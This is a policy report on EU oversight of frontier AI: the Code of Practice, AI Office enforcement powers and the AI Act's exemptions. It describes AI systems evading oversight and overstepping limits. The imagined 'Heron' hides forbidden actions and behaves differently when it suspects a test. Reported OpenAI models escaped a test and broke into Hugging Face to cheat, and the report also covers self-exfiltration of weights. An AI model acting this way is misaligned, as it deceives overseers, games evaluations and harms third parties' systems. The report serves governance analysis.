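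**Independent evaluators** must also test the model. They must not depend on the company, financially or otherwise, and they need enough access, which can include a version of the model with its safeguards removed. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests.

A company can do without outside evaluators only if the model is no riskier than one already accepted as safe, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must treat its own results as less certain. Neither exception applies to Heron. The outside team, which is better at eliciting bad behaviour, counts 26 hidden actions in 200 runs, or 13%.

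The company now has to judge whether the risk is acceptable, after adding a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that may fail. The Code does not set the size of the margin. On the company's own result of 8%, Heron would pass with a margin of one percentage point but fail with a margin of three. On the outside result, Heron exceeds the limit even without a margin. The company has to tell the AI Office how the outside findings influenced its decision, but the Code does not require it to accept them.

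Heron's developer does accept them. It may not go ahead until the risk is acceptable, so it must hold the model back or restrict its release, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. This rule also covers further development and the company's own use of the model. But the full assessment is compulsory only before a model goes on the market. Until then the company can rely on lighter tests at times it chooses, so Heron may spend months writing the company's software before it is fully assessed.

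**Safeguards.** The company retrains Heron, adds a second monitoring system and limits access to customers it has vetted. In the next 200 runs, Heron hides only four forbidden actions, or 2%. But in some runs its written reasoning includes a remark that this is probably a test. The safeguards may be working, or Heron may have learned to behave well when it detects signs of a test. The Code requires the company to use the best available techniques against such deception, but those techniques cannot rule it out. A developer could defend either releasing the model at this point or waiting under the Code.

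The Code's rules on responsibility are meant to keep this decision away from the people with the most to gain from a release. A company satisfies them if, among other things, a board committee oversees systemic risk and the executive who monitors that risk does not also run research or products.

**Security.** The company must also protect Heron from theft. It decides which attackers to plan for, but they must include disloyal staff and a criminal group of about ten professionals with several months and €1 million to spend. They must also include Heron itself, because the Code treats an AI that tries to copy its own weights as an insider threat. The company must plan for a foreign intelligence service only if it expects one to attack, as a leading developer should.

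The company sends the AI Office a Model Report by the day of release. The report explains why the company considers the risk acceptable and what would change that judgment. It includes the test results, at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test, and any reports from outside evaluators. It also describes how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

The AI Office does not have to approve the report, so Heron can go on sale the same day. If the Office trusts the company, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends a shorter one first.

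### Monitoring and incidents after release

The company must keep monitoring Heron while customers use it. It must give a suitable number of outside researchers free access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards, and may not retaliate against those who follow its rules. It can normally delay their publications by no more than 30 business days. If Heron remains among its most capable models, the company must update the Model Report at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or a better model is about to replace Heron.

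When a model contributes to serious harm, the Code sets deadlines for the company to send a first report to the AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities. The deadlines are counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

| What happened | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
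| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

If an agent running on Heron breaks into a supplier's server six weeks after release, the company has five days to report it. The company then reports every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that. It must also reconsider whether the risk is acceptable, and withdraw or restrict the model if it is not.

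The deadlines work less well for warning signs that hurt nobody. Suppose Heron deceives the company's monitoring during ordinary use, and staff notice before anything goes wrong. Such a near miss can oblige the company to update its Model Report, but it has no deadline of its own. California and New York have gone further. Their laws require a report when a model deceives its developer outside a test in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if no harm follows. California allows 15 days for the report and New York 72 hours, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

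### How experts drafted the Code

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reports. They started in autumn 2024. Nine of them were responsible for the safety chapter, in three working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald (risk assessment), Yoshua Bengio (technical safeguards) and former MEP Marietje Schaake (governance). A fourth group wrote the rules on transparency and copyright. Companies, academics and civil society groups could comment on the drafts.

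The experts published a third draft in March 2025 and took comments until the end of that month, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). They were supposed to finish by 2 May. The final version appeared on 10 July, just over three weeks before the duties began to apply (Jackson, *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook*, 2025).

The list of compulsory risks became shorter during drafting. The first draft, from November 2024, had six: the four in the final text, large-scale discrimination, and the use of AI to automate AI research. By the third draft, risks to fundamental rights were no longer compulsory, which led to the protest from civil society organisations. Under the final text, companies must at least consider such risks when they draw up their own list. Automated AI research is now listed as a possible cause of loss of control rather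 than as a separate risk.

Groups worried about catastrophe did well out of this, while rights groups lost the point they cared about most. On the procedure, the result was closer to a draw:

| Subject | What safety groups gained | What companies kept |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | Measurable tiers, set in advance | The choice of tiers and safety margin |
| Outside evaluation | The normal rule, with deep access | Two exceptions |
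| Release | No release while the risk is unacceptable | No need for the AI Office's approval |
| Openness | Unredacted framework for the AI Office | Public summaries only where needed to assess or reduce risk |

The table compares outcomes with what each side wanted, but it cannot show who caused them. Several of the experts who did the drafting already worked on AI safety and may have needed little persuading by groups such as Pour Demain. They later wrote about "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints.

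The exception for models no riskier than a safe one saves companies from repeating expensive tests on minor variants. But a company can use any model that was on the market before the Code appeared as the safe model, even if it never went through the Code's process, as long as the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

### Who signed and who refused

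As of September 2026, the Commission listed 21 signatories to the whole Code. The American ones include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow and WRITER. The European ones include Mistral, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb, LINAGORA and Pleias. The others are Cohere, from Canada, Bria AI, from Israel, and the smaller AI Studio Delta, Dweve and Open Hippo. The list is shorter than in August 2025, when Euronews counted 26 early signatories.

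The safety chapter has little practical effect on most of these signatories. The experts who drafted it assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have models with systemic risk.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the rest of the Code as "overreach", according to TechInformed. The safety chapter is the most relevant one to catastrophic risk. xAI must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

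Meta refused to sign any part of the Code, arguing that it restricts innovation and that Europe was on the wrong path with AI. Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, have not signed either. If any of these companies offers a model with systemic risk in the EU, it must show the AI Office another adequate way of complying. interface's *The GPAI Code of Practice* expects most providers to find the Code more practical, because other routes may attract closer scrutiny.

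### How company practice compares with the Code

The available studies measure companies' practices against standards other than the Code, so they only suggest how well companies follow it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the published safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The researchers, who work at SaferAI, add that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The criteria are also stricter than the Code, so a company that scored 34% has not necessarily broken any commitment to the EU.

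The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies in July 2026, on evidence collected up to 3 June. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, gave the marks. They saw the relevant parts of the Code alongside the evidence, but as background and not as a marking scheme. The results for the six American and European companies show that a signature is a poor guide to practice:

| Company | Code of Practice | Overall grade | Commitments found on telling governments about incidents or risks |
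|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | C+ | Procedure designed for EU and Californian law |
| OpenAI | Signed | C | No written requirement to notify any outside body |
| Google DeepMind | Signed (as Google) | C | Aims to share information about serious unmitigated risks |
| Meta | Refused | D+ | Summaries of risks from internal use, "as appropriate" |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | F | None found |
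| Mistral | Signed | F | None found |

OpenAI's entry, which comes from its own answer to a survey, is odd because the company promised to report serious incidents to the AI Office when it signed the Code. The answer may refer only to OpenAI's internal policies. Later that month, OpenAI set out how its safety work fits the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

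Two of the other findings bear directly on the Code. Company frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, which is hard to reconcile with the Code's requirement for measurable tiers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approach a danger threshold. These changes are not automatically breaches, because the Code still bars signatories from proceeding when they judge the risk unacceptable, whatever their public policies now promise. Anthropic also has a separate framework for complying with EU and Californian law. But each company decides how much risk is acceptable, and one that no longer wants to pause alone has a motive to set that limit higher.

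Mistral's F also needs careful interpretation. The Institute found no published safety framework, and Mistral did not answer its survey. But while the Code requires a company to send its framework to the AI Office, the company has to publish a summary only if that helps to assess or reduce risk. Mistral could have a good framework that the public has never seen, though its weak results on safety tests make that seem less likely. The Institute concedes that it cannot easily tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also campaigns for stricter rules, which is a reason to give the evidence it collected more weight than its letter grades.

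The AI Office can see documents that were not available for these studies. According to Uuk, in November 2026 the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their risk assessments after the year's incidents, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Code already requires companies to disclose in their Model Reports when a model becomes harder to monitor, for example because people can no longer follow its written reasoning as well as before.

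## How the AI Office enforces the rules

From August 2025 to August 2026, providers of general-purpose models had duties under the AI Act that nobody could enforce. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test and broken into another company's computers. By early December the Commission had sent questions to more than 30 companies, but no fine, recall or other order against any of them was publicly known.

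The AI Office's staff investigate, but the whole Commission, which also conducts the EU's trade policy, decides whether to fine an American company.

### From an alert to a fine

The AI Office prefers to start by talking to providers. The European Commission calls these "technical compliance dialogues" a "first tool of choice". It held them throughout the first year, planned to intensify them after 2 August, and keeps its formal powers for cases they do not resolve.

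Those powers form a rough sequence. Suppose Heron, the imagined model that sometimes hides forbidden actions, is on sale in the EU, and members of the Scientific Panel suspect it is more dangerous than its provider admits. They can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The European Commission's *Article 90*, which reproduces that part of the Act, allows an alert when the panel suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. The panel has to set out the facts and its reasons, and may gather evidence on its own initiative.

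At least a simple majority of the panel must support an alert, according to Springlex (2025), a site that reproduces EU laws. The panel currently has 60 members, so an alert needs 31 of them, while a proposal to request information needs only 20. The higher threshold makes sense because an alert could damage a company's reputation, but it may also delay a warning when the evidence is ambiguous. The Commission decides whether to act, with or without an alert.

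The next step is usually a request for information. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the Commission can demand the documents a provider has to keep and any other information needed to check compliance. The Commission must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers. Lawyers may reply for the company, but the company is still responsible for what they write. In Heron's case, the Office would want the records behind the final test result of 2%, especially the runs in which Heron wrote that it was probably being tested.

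If the answers do not settle whether the provider is complying, the Office can test the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows an evaluation to investigate systemic risk, whether or not the company's answers were adequate. The Office must first consult the AI Board. It may use independent experts, including members of the panel, and the Commission can demand access to the model and its source code. Testers could then repeat Heron's 200 runs in a setting that looks less like a test. The detailed rules for such evaluations entered into force on 10 August, according to the *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which had commented on the draft.

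Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission require safeguards when an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw the model or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also affects customers who already have the model. The article sets no separate condition for these harsher measures, only the general one that they be "necessary and appropriate". The EU's courts would still expect a recall to be proportionate, so the Commission would be wise to evaluate a model first.

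A recall would work well for Heron because customers reach it through the company's servers, and the company can cut off their access. It would be much less effective for a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

The provider can avoid an order by offering to add safeguards. If the Commission accepts, it can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. For a small office this may be the most useful power, because it can produce a change in weeks that might take years through a contested order.

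The Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or through negligence. It can also fine one that gives misleading answers, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a required measure, even if the model turns out to be safe. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Heron's provider has a turnover of €4 billion, it could be fined up to €120 million. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could lose 30% of a year's revenue.

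Before fining a company, the Commission must show it the preliminary findings and let it respond. The Commission must also take account of any commitments the company made under the Code of Practice. The company can challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

A fine of 3% of turnover may cost the largest developers less than holding back a leading model for several months. Losing the European market is a more serious threat, but the Commission would find it harder to carry out, because European customers would lose the product too.

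### Complaints and whistleblowers

The Office has three channels through which outsiders can report a breach:

| Channel | Who can use it | What they can report | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint tool | Any person or organisation | Breaches by AI systems that the Office supervises | No |
| Downstream channel | Companies that build AI systems on another provider's model | Breaches of the rules for models | No |
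| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider | Breaches involving models, or systems that the Office supervises | Yes |

The public cannot use the first channel to complain about the duties on systemic risk, because the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* expressly excludes infringements of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the main duties for models. The second channel covers those articles, but the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires complainants to explain why they qualify as downstream providers. A company whose servers were attacked by an escaped agent could therefore complain only if it also built products on a model from the agent's provider. PauseAI could write a letter, but it could not use either channel to complain about these duties.

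Companies that do qualify must identify themselves to the Office, which promises to handle complaints confidentially. FLI had asked for this protection in April.

Whistleblowers are probably the best source of information about loss of control, since a company's staff may see a model misbehave long before anyone outside does. They can send documents in any EU language and answer follow-up questions without giving their names, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Until 2 August, people who reported breaches of the AI Act had to rely mainly on the Office's promise of confidentiality. The EU's general law on whistleblowers now also protects them against retaliation, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. But an engineer in San Francisco may doubt how much a European law can help them if they report an American employer.

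### The breach of Hugging Face

The new powers followed an incident in which two OpenAI models, including Sol, then the company's flagship, escaped a secure test environment. They broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to cheat on the test they were taking. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, calls it the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test and attacking another company's working systems.

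Anthropic announced on 30 July that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests. A Meta model was involved in another incident in August. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that experts saw two familiar dangers in the Hugging Face case: loss of control over advanced AI and the use of models for cyberattacks.

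Accounts differ on how the EU found out about the incidents. Brando Benifei, one of the two MEPs who led the Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from "a company blog post" (translated), according to 高. According to a wire report carried by Euronext, Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them before the incidents became public. The officials were better placed to know, but they also had a reason to deny being surprised. On either account, the Commission depended on what the companies chose to disclose.

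The same officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, as Foo (2026) reported for Reuters. The officials had not yet decided whether to follow up formally. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, told Soares that Europe's response to the first such intrusion had been "silence".

Before August, the Commission had to wait for companies to offer it access to new models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI approached the Commission, while talks with Anthropic went less smoothly, according to The Decoder. By June, Anthropic had offered its Mythos model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, as Pisonero Hernández reported. A company that offers access voluntarily can decide who gets it and on what terms. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to set the terms itself, if it is willing to use that power.

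### Three rounds of questions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were less simple than the title suggests.

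Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, saw a change from the "very cooperative" supervision of the first year. The Office now expected companies to have checked whether their models counted as general-purpose or as a systemic risk, prepared their documents, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

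The August requests came after the hacking incidents, but they went to so many companies that they look more like a survey of the industry than an inquiry into OpenAI. This was a sensible way to begin, because the Office needs to know which companies have done the basic work before it can choose which to examine more closely. *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) had reported that the Office would probably begin with problems common to all providers, such as safety and security.

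On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said, "It is high time for these providers to get their house in order", and added that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026), who quotes him in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (EU threatens AI providers with model recall), notes that the Commission had never before raised this possibility in connection with particular incidents.

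The second round dealt directly with the escapes. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, disclosed at an AI summit in Dublin that the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The questions concerned the Hugging Face breach and the three companies that Anthropic's models had entered. The Office sent them after deciding that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

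The inquiry is also a test of the law. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. Lawyers disagree, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. It may matter whether the models were already on sale in Europe, but in September the Commission would not say which versions were available there.

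In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, how the companies had changed their safety practices and whether new models were harder to monitor. Uuk summarises these questions from a report by Maximilian Henning for the news site Rapporteur.

The question about numbers suggests that, almost four months after the first disclosures, the Commission still lacked a complete count of the incidents, or at least one it trusted. The question about monitoring may matter more in the long run, because a developer that cannot follow what a model is doing may not know it has an incident to report.

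| Sent | Recipients | Main subjects | Publicly known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 August | More than 30 companies | Compliance with the rules for models; extra questions on systemic risk | No penalty or order |
| Disclosed in mid-October | OpenAI and Anthropic | Security, outside evaluation, monitoring of use | Further questions in November |
| November | OpenAI and Anthropic | Number of incidents, effects in the EU, changes in safety practice, models that are harder to monitor | Commission still gathering information in late November |

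The companies' answers are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the inquiry has already made OpenAI or Anthropic more careful. A company may improve its safeguards as soon as it receives a pointed question, to avoid having to explain later why it did nothing. That would be a success for the AI Office, but neither the Commission nor its critics could easily demonstrate it.

### About 70 people for more than 30 companies

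Estimates of the size of the AI Office's safety unit vary a little. Virkkunen told the Parliament in June that it had more than 40 people. Stan put it at 36 in late July, and two days later a Commission official told Soares it had 38. The official also counted 34 people in the unit for regulation and compliance, out of 145 staff in the whole Office.

The two units together have 71 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. That is a little over two people for each company that received questions in August, and many of the staff also have other work, such as writing guidelines. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind July's open letter on enforcement, estimated that only about 35 people worked on enforcement. She wanted them to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. In her view, they could start with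 cyber risks but should not neglect biological weapons or loss of control just because there had been no visible "warning shot". The incidents with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have since made loss of control much harder to ignore.

The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to these two units, the total would be 109. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, or 51 more than that total. Pour Demain campaigns for stricter supervision, so a high estimate is to be expected.

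People usually compare the AI Office with the UK AI Security Institute. The institute began with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million, according to figures from the Centre for Future Generations in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Its founders also freed it from much of the British government's bureaucracy, which helped it to hire. The comparison is unfair to the AI Office in one respect, because the institute was set up to do research, while the Office also has to run legal proceedings that will stand up in court. But both need the same kind of technical staff, and at least two people left the Office for the institute in 2025.

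The gap with the laboratories is even wider. The largest employ thousands of people, and their researchers can study a model for months before anyone in Brussels sees it. The AI Office needs enough specialists to notice when a company has run the wrong test or left out an inconvenient result, but it does not need to match the laboratories' numbers, just as a tax authority does not need as many accountants as the companies it audits.

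The Office has some outside help. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who studies how to verify and control AI systems, became its lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Scientific Panel can supply evaluators, and contractors such as CeSIA can design tests. None of them can replace permanent staff, who must decide what the evidence means and defend their conclusions against a company's lawyers.

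### Voss, Benifei and the Commission's defence

Axel Voss, a German conservative MEP, has pressed for a stronger AI Office. Transformer cites him to support its view that even 160 staff in the whole Office might be too few. Voss has also called for mandatory testing before release, which goes further because it would give the Office evidence about a model before anything went wrong.

After the Hugging Face breach, Benifei called on the AI Office to use the powers it already has more actively.

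The Commission answers that the law is strong enough because companies must assess and reduce risks or face large fines or even bans, according to AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026). Regnier said in September that "the AI Act is fully enforced." Virkkunen said in Dublin that the Commission was ready to take "all necessary steps".

Few regulators anywhere can demand a frontier model's source code, test the model and order its developer to take it off the market, so the Commission has a good case on paper. But Regnier's claim was premature. The Commission had sent its first questions only three weeks earlier and could fairly say little more than that enforcement had begun.

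The AI Office has good reasons to go slowly. A badly prepared fine could fail in court and leave the Office weaker, particularly while lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Commission also has to expect retaliation from Washington. Soares reports that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law in July, President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price". But that fine suggests that American anger alone does not stop the Commission.

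Caution about fines is a weaker reason not to test the models. The Commission can order an evaluation to investigate systemic risk without first proving that a company broke the law, and a company would struggle to portray a test as a punishment. An evaluation would also give the Office its own evidence, which it needs to judge the answers from OpenAI and Anthropic. Laboratories replace their models every few months, so an inquiry that relies on correspondence may finish only after the model in question has been replaced.

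Touzet expected the first three to six months of enforcement to "set the tone for years". The sixth month ends in early February 2027. The AI Board, which the Office must consult before any evaluation, should next meet in early March, though the Office could presumably consult it sooner.

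## What the AI Act leaves out and which other laws apply

The AI Act exempts military systems, pure research and much of what happens to a model before its release. It also lets companies release even the most capable models without anyone's permission. Other laws cover parts of these gaps, but legislators wrote them to address hackers, search engines and faulty products rather than loss of control over AI.

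### Military and national security uses

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by ministries or private contractors. If a defence ministry built a commercial model into an agent that searches for weaknesses in an enemy's power grid, the Act would not require anyone to assess the agent, even though an error could black out a city.

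The exemption applies to AI systems but not to the models they use. A laboratory that sells one model to both hospitals and armies still has to assess the model's systemic risks, and the AI Office can ask about them. But the Office cannot examine the military product, including the tools and permissions that the army gives it, even though those largely determine how much damage a loss of control could do. The preamble to the EU AI Act (2024) also exempts the later military use of a system that a company originally sold to civilians.

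Negotiators settled the exemption in the final stage of the trilogues, according to Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*. It exists because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. Verfassungsblog warns that national security, which is exempt, is hard to separate from public security, which is not. An interior ministry might use one system to look for both foreign spies and violent protesters. The word "exclusively" in the exemption suggests that the Act would then apply, at least to the search for protesters.

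### Scientific research

Article 2(6) exempts models and systems developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". If a university institute trained a model solely to design viral proteins for its own experiments, the Act would not apply, however dangerous the designs. Biosafety law would still govern the laboratory work. The exemption would probably end if the institute sold access to the model.

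The Act doesn't define scientific research. Recital 25 contrasts it with "product-oriented" research, which is exempt only until the resulting model or system goes on the market or into service. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, looks to REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, for a boundary between the two. REACH counts work as scientific research if it is done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and counts scaling up production in a pilot plant as product-oriented. By analogy, training a small model to deceive people in order to study deception would be scientific research, while using AI to make more efficient use of a company's chips would be product-oriented.

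Pistillo concedes that the analogy has limits. CERN's particle collider is pure science on an enormous scale, and the EU's data protection law counts technological development and privately funded work as scientific research. A company could therefore try to describe a model that automates its AI research as a scientific instrument. Most such claims should fail on the word "sole", because the company will use the results in its next product.

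### Testing and development before release

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model or system before it goes on the market or into service. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were being tested, so the exemption could cover the most serious known case of AI escaping control. The exemption would not apply if OpenAI was already selling the same versions in the EU.

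The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. An accidental escape fits this definition badly, because OpenAI never planned a trial on Hugging Face's servers.

The Commission nevertheless expects providers to manage risk during development. Under its guidelines, a model's life cycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run", as quoted by PPC Land, a marketing news site. The duties apply from then on, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Under the Code of Practice, signatories may continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable.

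The Act's text gives the Commission some support. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development, and under Article 52 they may have to notify the Commission of a model months before its release. These provisions would make little sense if the Act covered nothing that happened before a sale.

One way to reconcile the texts is to say that a company takes on the duties by selling a model in the EU, and must then show that it managed the risks from the start of training. This works for documents and risk assessments, but less well for accidents. If a model escapes during a test in March and goes on sale in June, the company may have had no duty in March to prevent the escape. On the Commission's reading, the company had to keep the test secure all along.

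The Commission's reading is the better one for a model that its developer intends to sell in Europe. But the exemption is in the Act itself, and the Commission's guidelines are not binding. The Commission acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### Models used only inside the company

AI companies often use their best models before anyone else can. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. The evaluation group METR found that in February and March 2026, companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones. Safety researchers worry most about companies using these models to build the next generation of AI, because errors or hidden tendencies could pass from one model to its successors.

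The Act never mentions such internal use by name, and its provisions conflict:

| Provision | Content | Does it bring internal use under the Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(1)(a) | Covers models only when a provider places them on the market, but also covers systems put into service | No, for models |
| Article 3(63) | Leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market | No |
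| Article 3(11) | Counts supplying a system "for own use in the Union" as putting it into service | Yes, for systems |
| Article 2(1)(c) | Covers foreign systems if people in the EU use their output | Yes, for systems, if European staff use the results |
| Recital 97 | Treats a model as on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that into service | Yes |
| Recital 97, later sentence | Exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights | No |

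Pistillo's most persuasive argument that the Act covers AI used inside a company combines Article 3(11) with Recital 97. A model is of little use to a company's researchers until they give it tools, data and permission to act, which makes it part of a system. When the company puts that system into service for its own staff in the EU, the model inside it counts as on the market. Pistillo adds that it would be perverse for the Act to cover weak internal systems but leave out the most capable ones.

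The later sentence of Recital 97 weakens this argument. Pistillo quotes the Commission's guidelines as listing use for "internal processes" among the ways to place a model on the market. The law firm Freshfields gives the guidelines' full example, which covers an internal process only if the process is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. Pistillo cites the recital's version of this condition in a footnote but gives it little weight.

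Much therefore depends on the word "essential". If the company that makes Heron, the imagined model that sometimes hides what it does, uses it to write code for a successor, the company can argue that today's customers would get the same product without that work. The Commission can reply that without that work the company would have no successor to sell. That reply will become stronger as AI does more of the research, because a company that could not build its next model without AI would find it hard to argue that the AI is inessential.

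The Act's reach also depends on location. If only engineers in San Francisco use Heron and none of its output reaches Europe, the Act would not cover it, even on Pistillo's reading. To stay outside the Act, a company with an office in Dublin could keep its staff there from using unreleased models.

The Code requires signatories to disclose some internal use. Their Model Report must describe how they have used a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code. But the report is due only when the model goes on sale, and a voluntary code cannot extend the Act to models it does not cover. By contrast, California's SB 53 explicitly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their frontier models.

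### No approval before release and no limit on capability

Article 55 does not require a provider to ask permission or get an outside certificate before releasing a model, even one that could help attack a power grid. The Act is stricter about some less powerful technology. Under Article 43, an independent body must check certain biometric systems, which can include face recognition software, before they go on sale if the provider has not fully applied official standards.

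The bans in Article 5, as listed by the European Commission, all concern what people do with AI or what a product does to people. None prohibits AI above a certain level of capability. The computing threshold in Article 51 triggers duties but doesn't limit a model's size or power.

Suppose Heron's developer finds that the model can copy itself to an outside computer and keep running there. The Act does not ban the company from training Heron further or selling it. The company must reduce the risk, but it decides how much risk is acceptable. The Commission could order a recall. The EU can therefore act against one dangerous model, usually after its release, but it has no general rule against building others like it.

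### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", which brought it under the DSA's strictest rules, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had 159 million monthly users in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million.

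OpenAI's new duties under the DSA start in January 2027. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the company must assess and reduce risks, including those to elections, public security, public health and minors. It must also undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU*. That is twice the AI Act's rate for models.

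Of the four risks in the Code of Practice, the DSA mainly helps with harmful manipulation. If ChatGPT steered millions of voters towards false claims, outside researchers could use their access under the DSA to look for the pattern. The AI Act gives them no such access. However, the 159 million are users of ChatGPT's search function, and Vermeulen and Lemoine consider it an open question whether the same duties apply to the ordinary chat function, which may answer without searching the web. The DSA is much less useful against loss of control, because it doesn't cover unreleased research models or coding agents that don't work as a search engine or platform.

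### The cybersecurity laws

The Cyber Resilience Act, or EU Regulation 2024/2847 (2024), applies to manufacturers that sell software and connected devices in the EU. Since September 2026, they have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a weakness in a product. Most of their other duties, including designing products securely and fixing weaknesses, begin in December 2027. The law should leave fewer weaknesses for an AI agent to exploit. A coding agent that customers install on their own computers would normally count as a product, but a service available only through a website generally doesn't. The law also excludes products made exclusively for national security or defence.

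The NIS2 Directive protects the organisations that such an agent might attack. It applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health care, cloud computing and data centres. They must manage their cyber risks and send an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident, followed by a fuller report within 72 hours. Because NIS2 is a directive, each country has to write it into national law. Many missed the October 2024 deadline.

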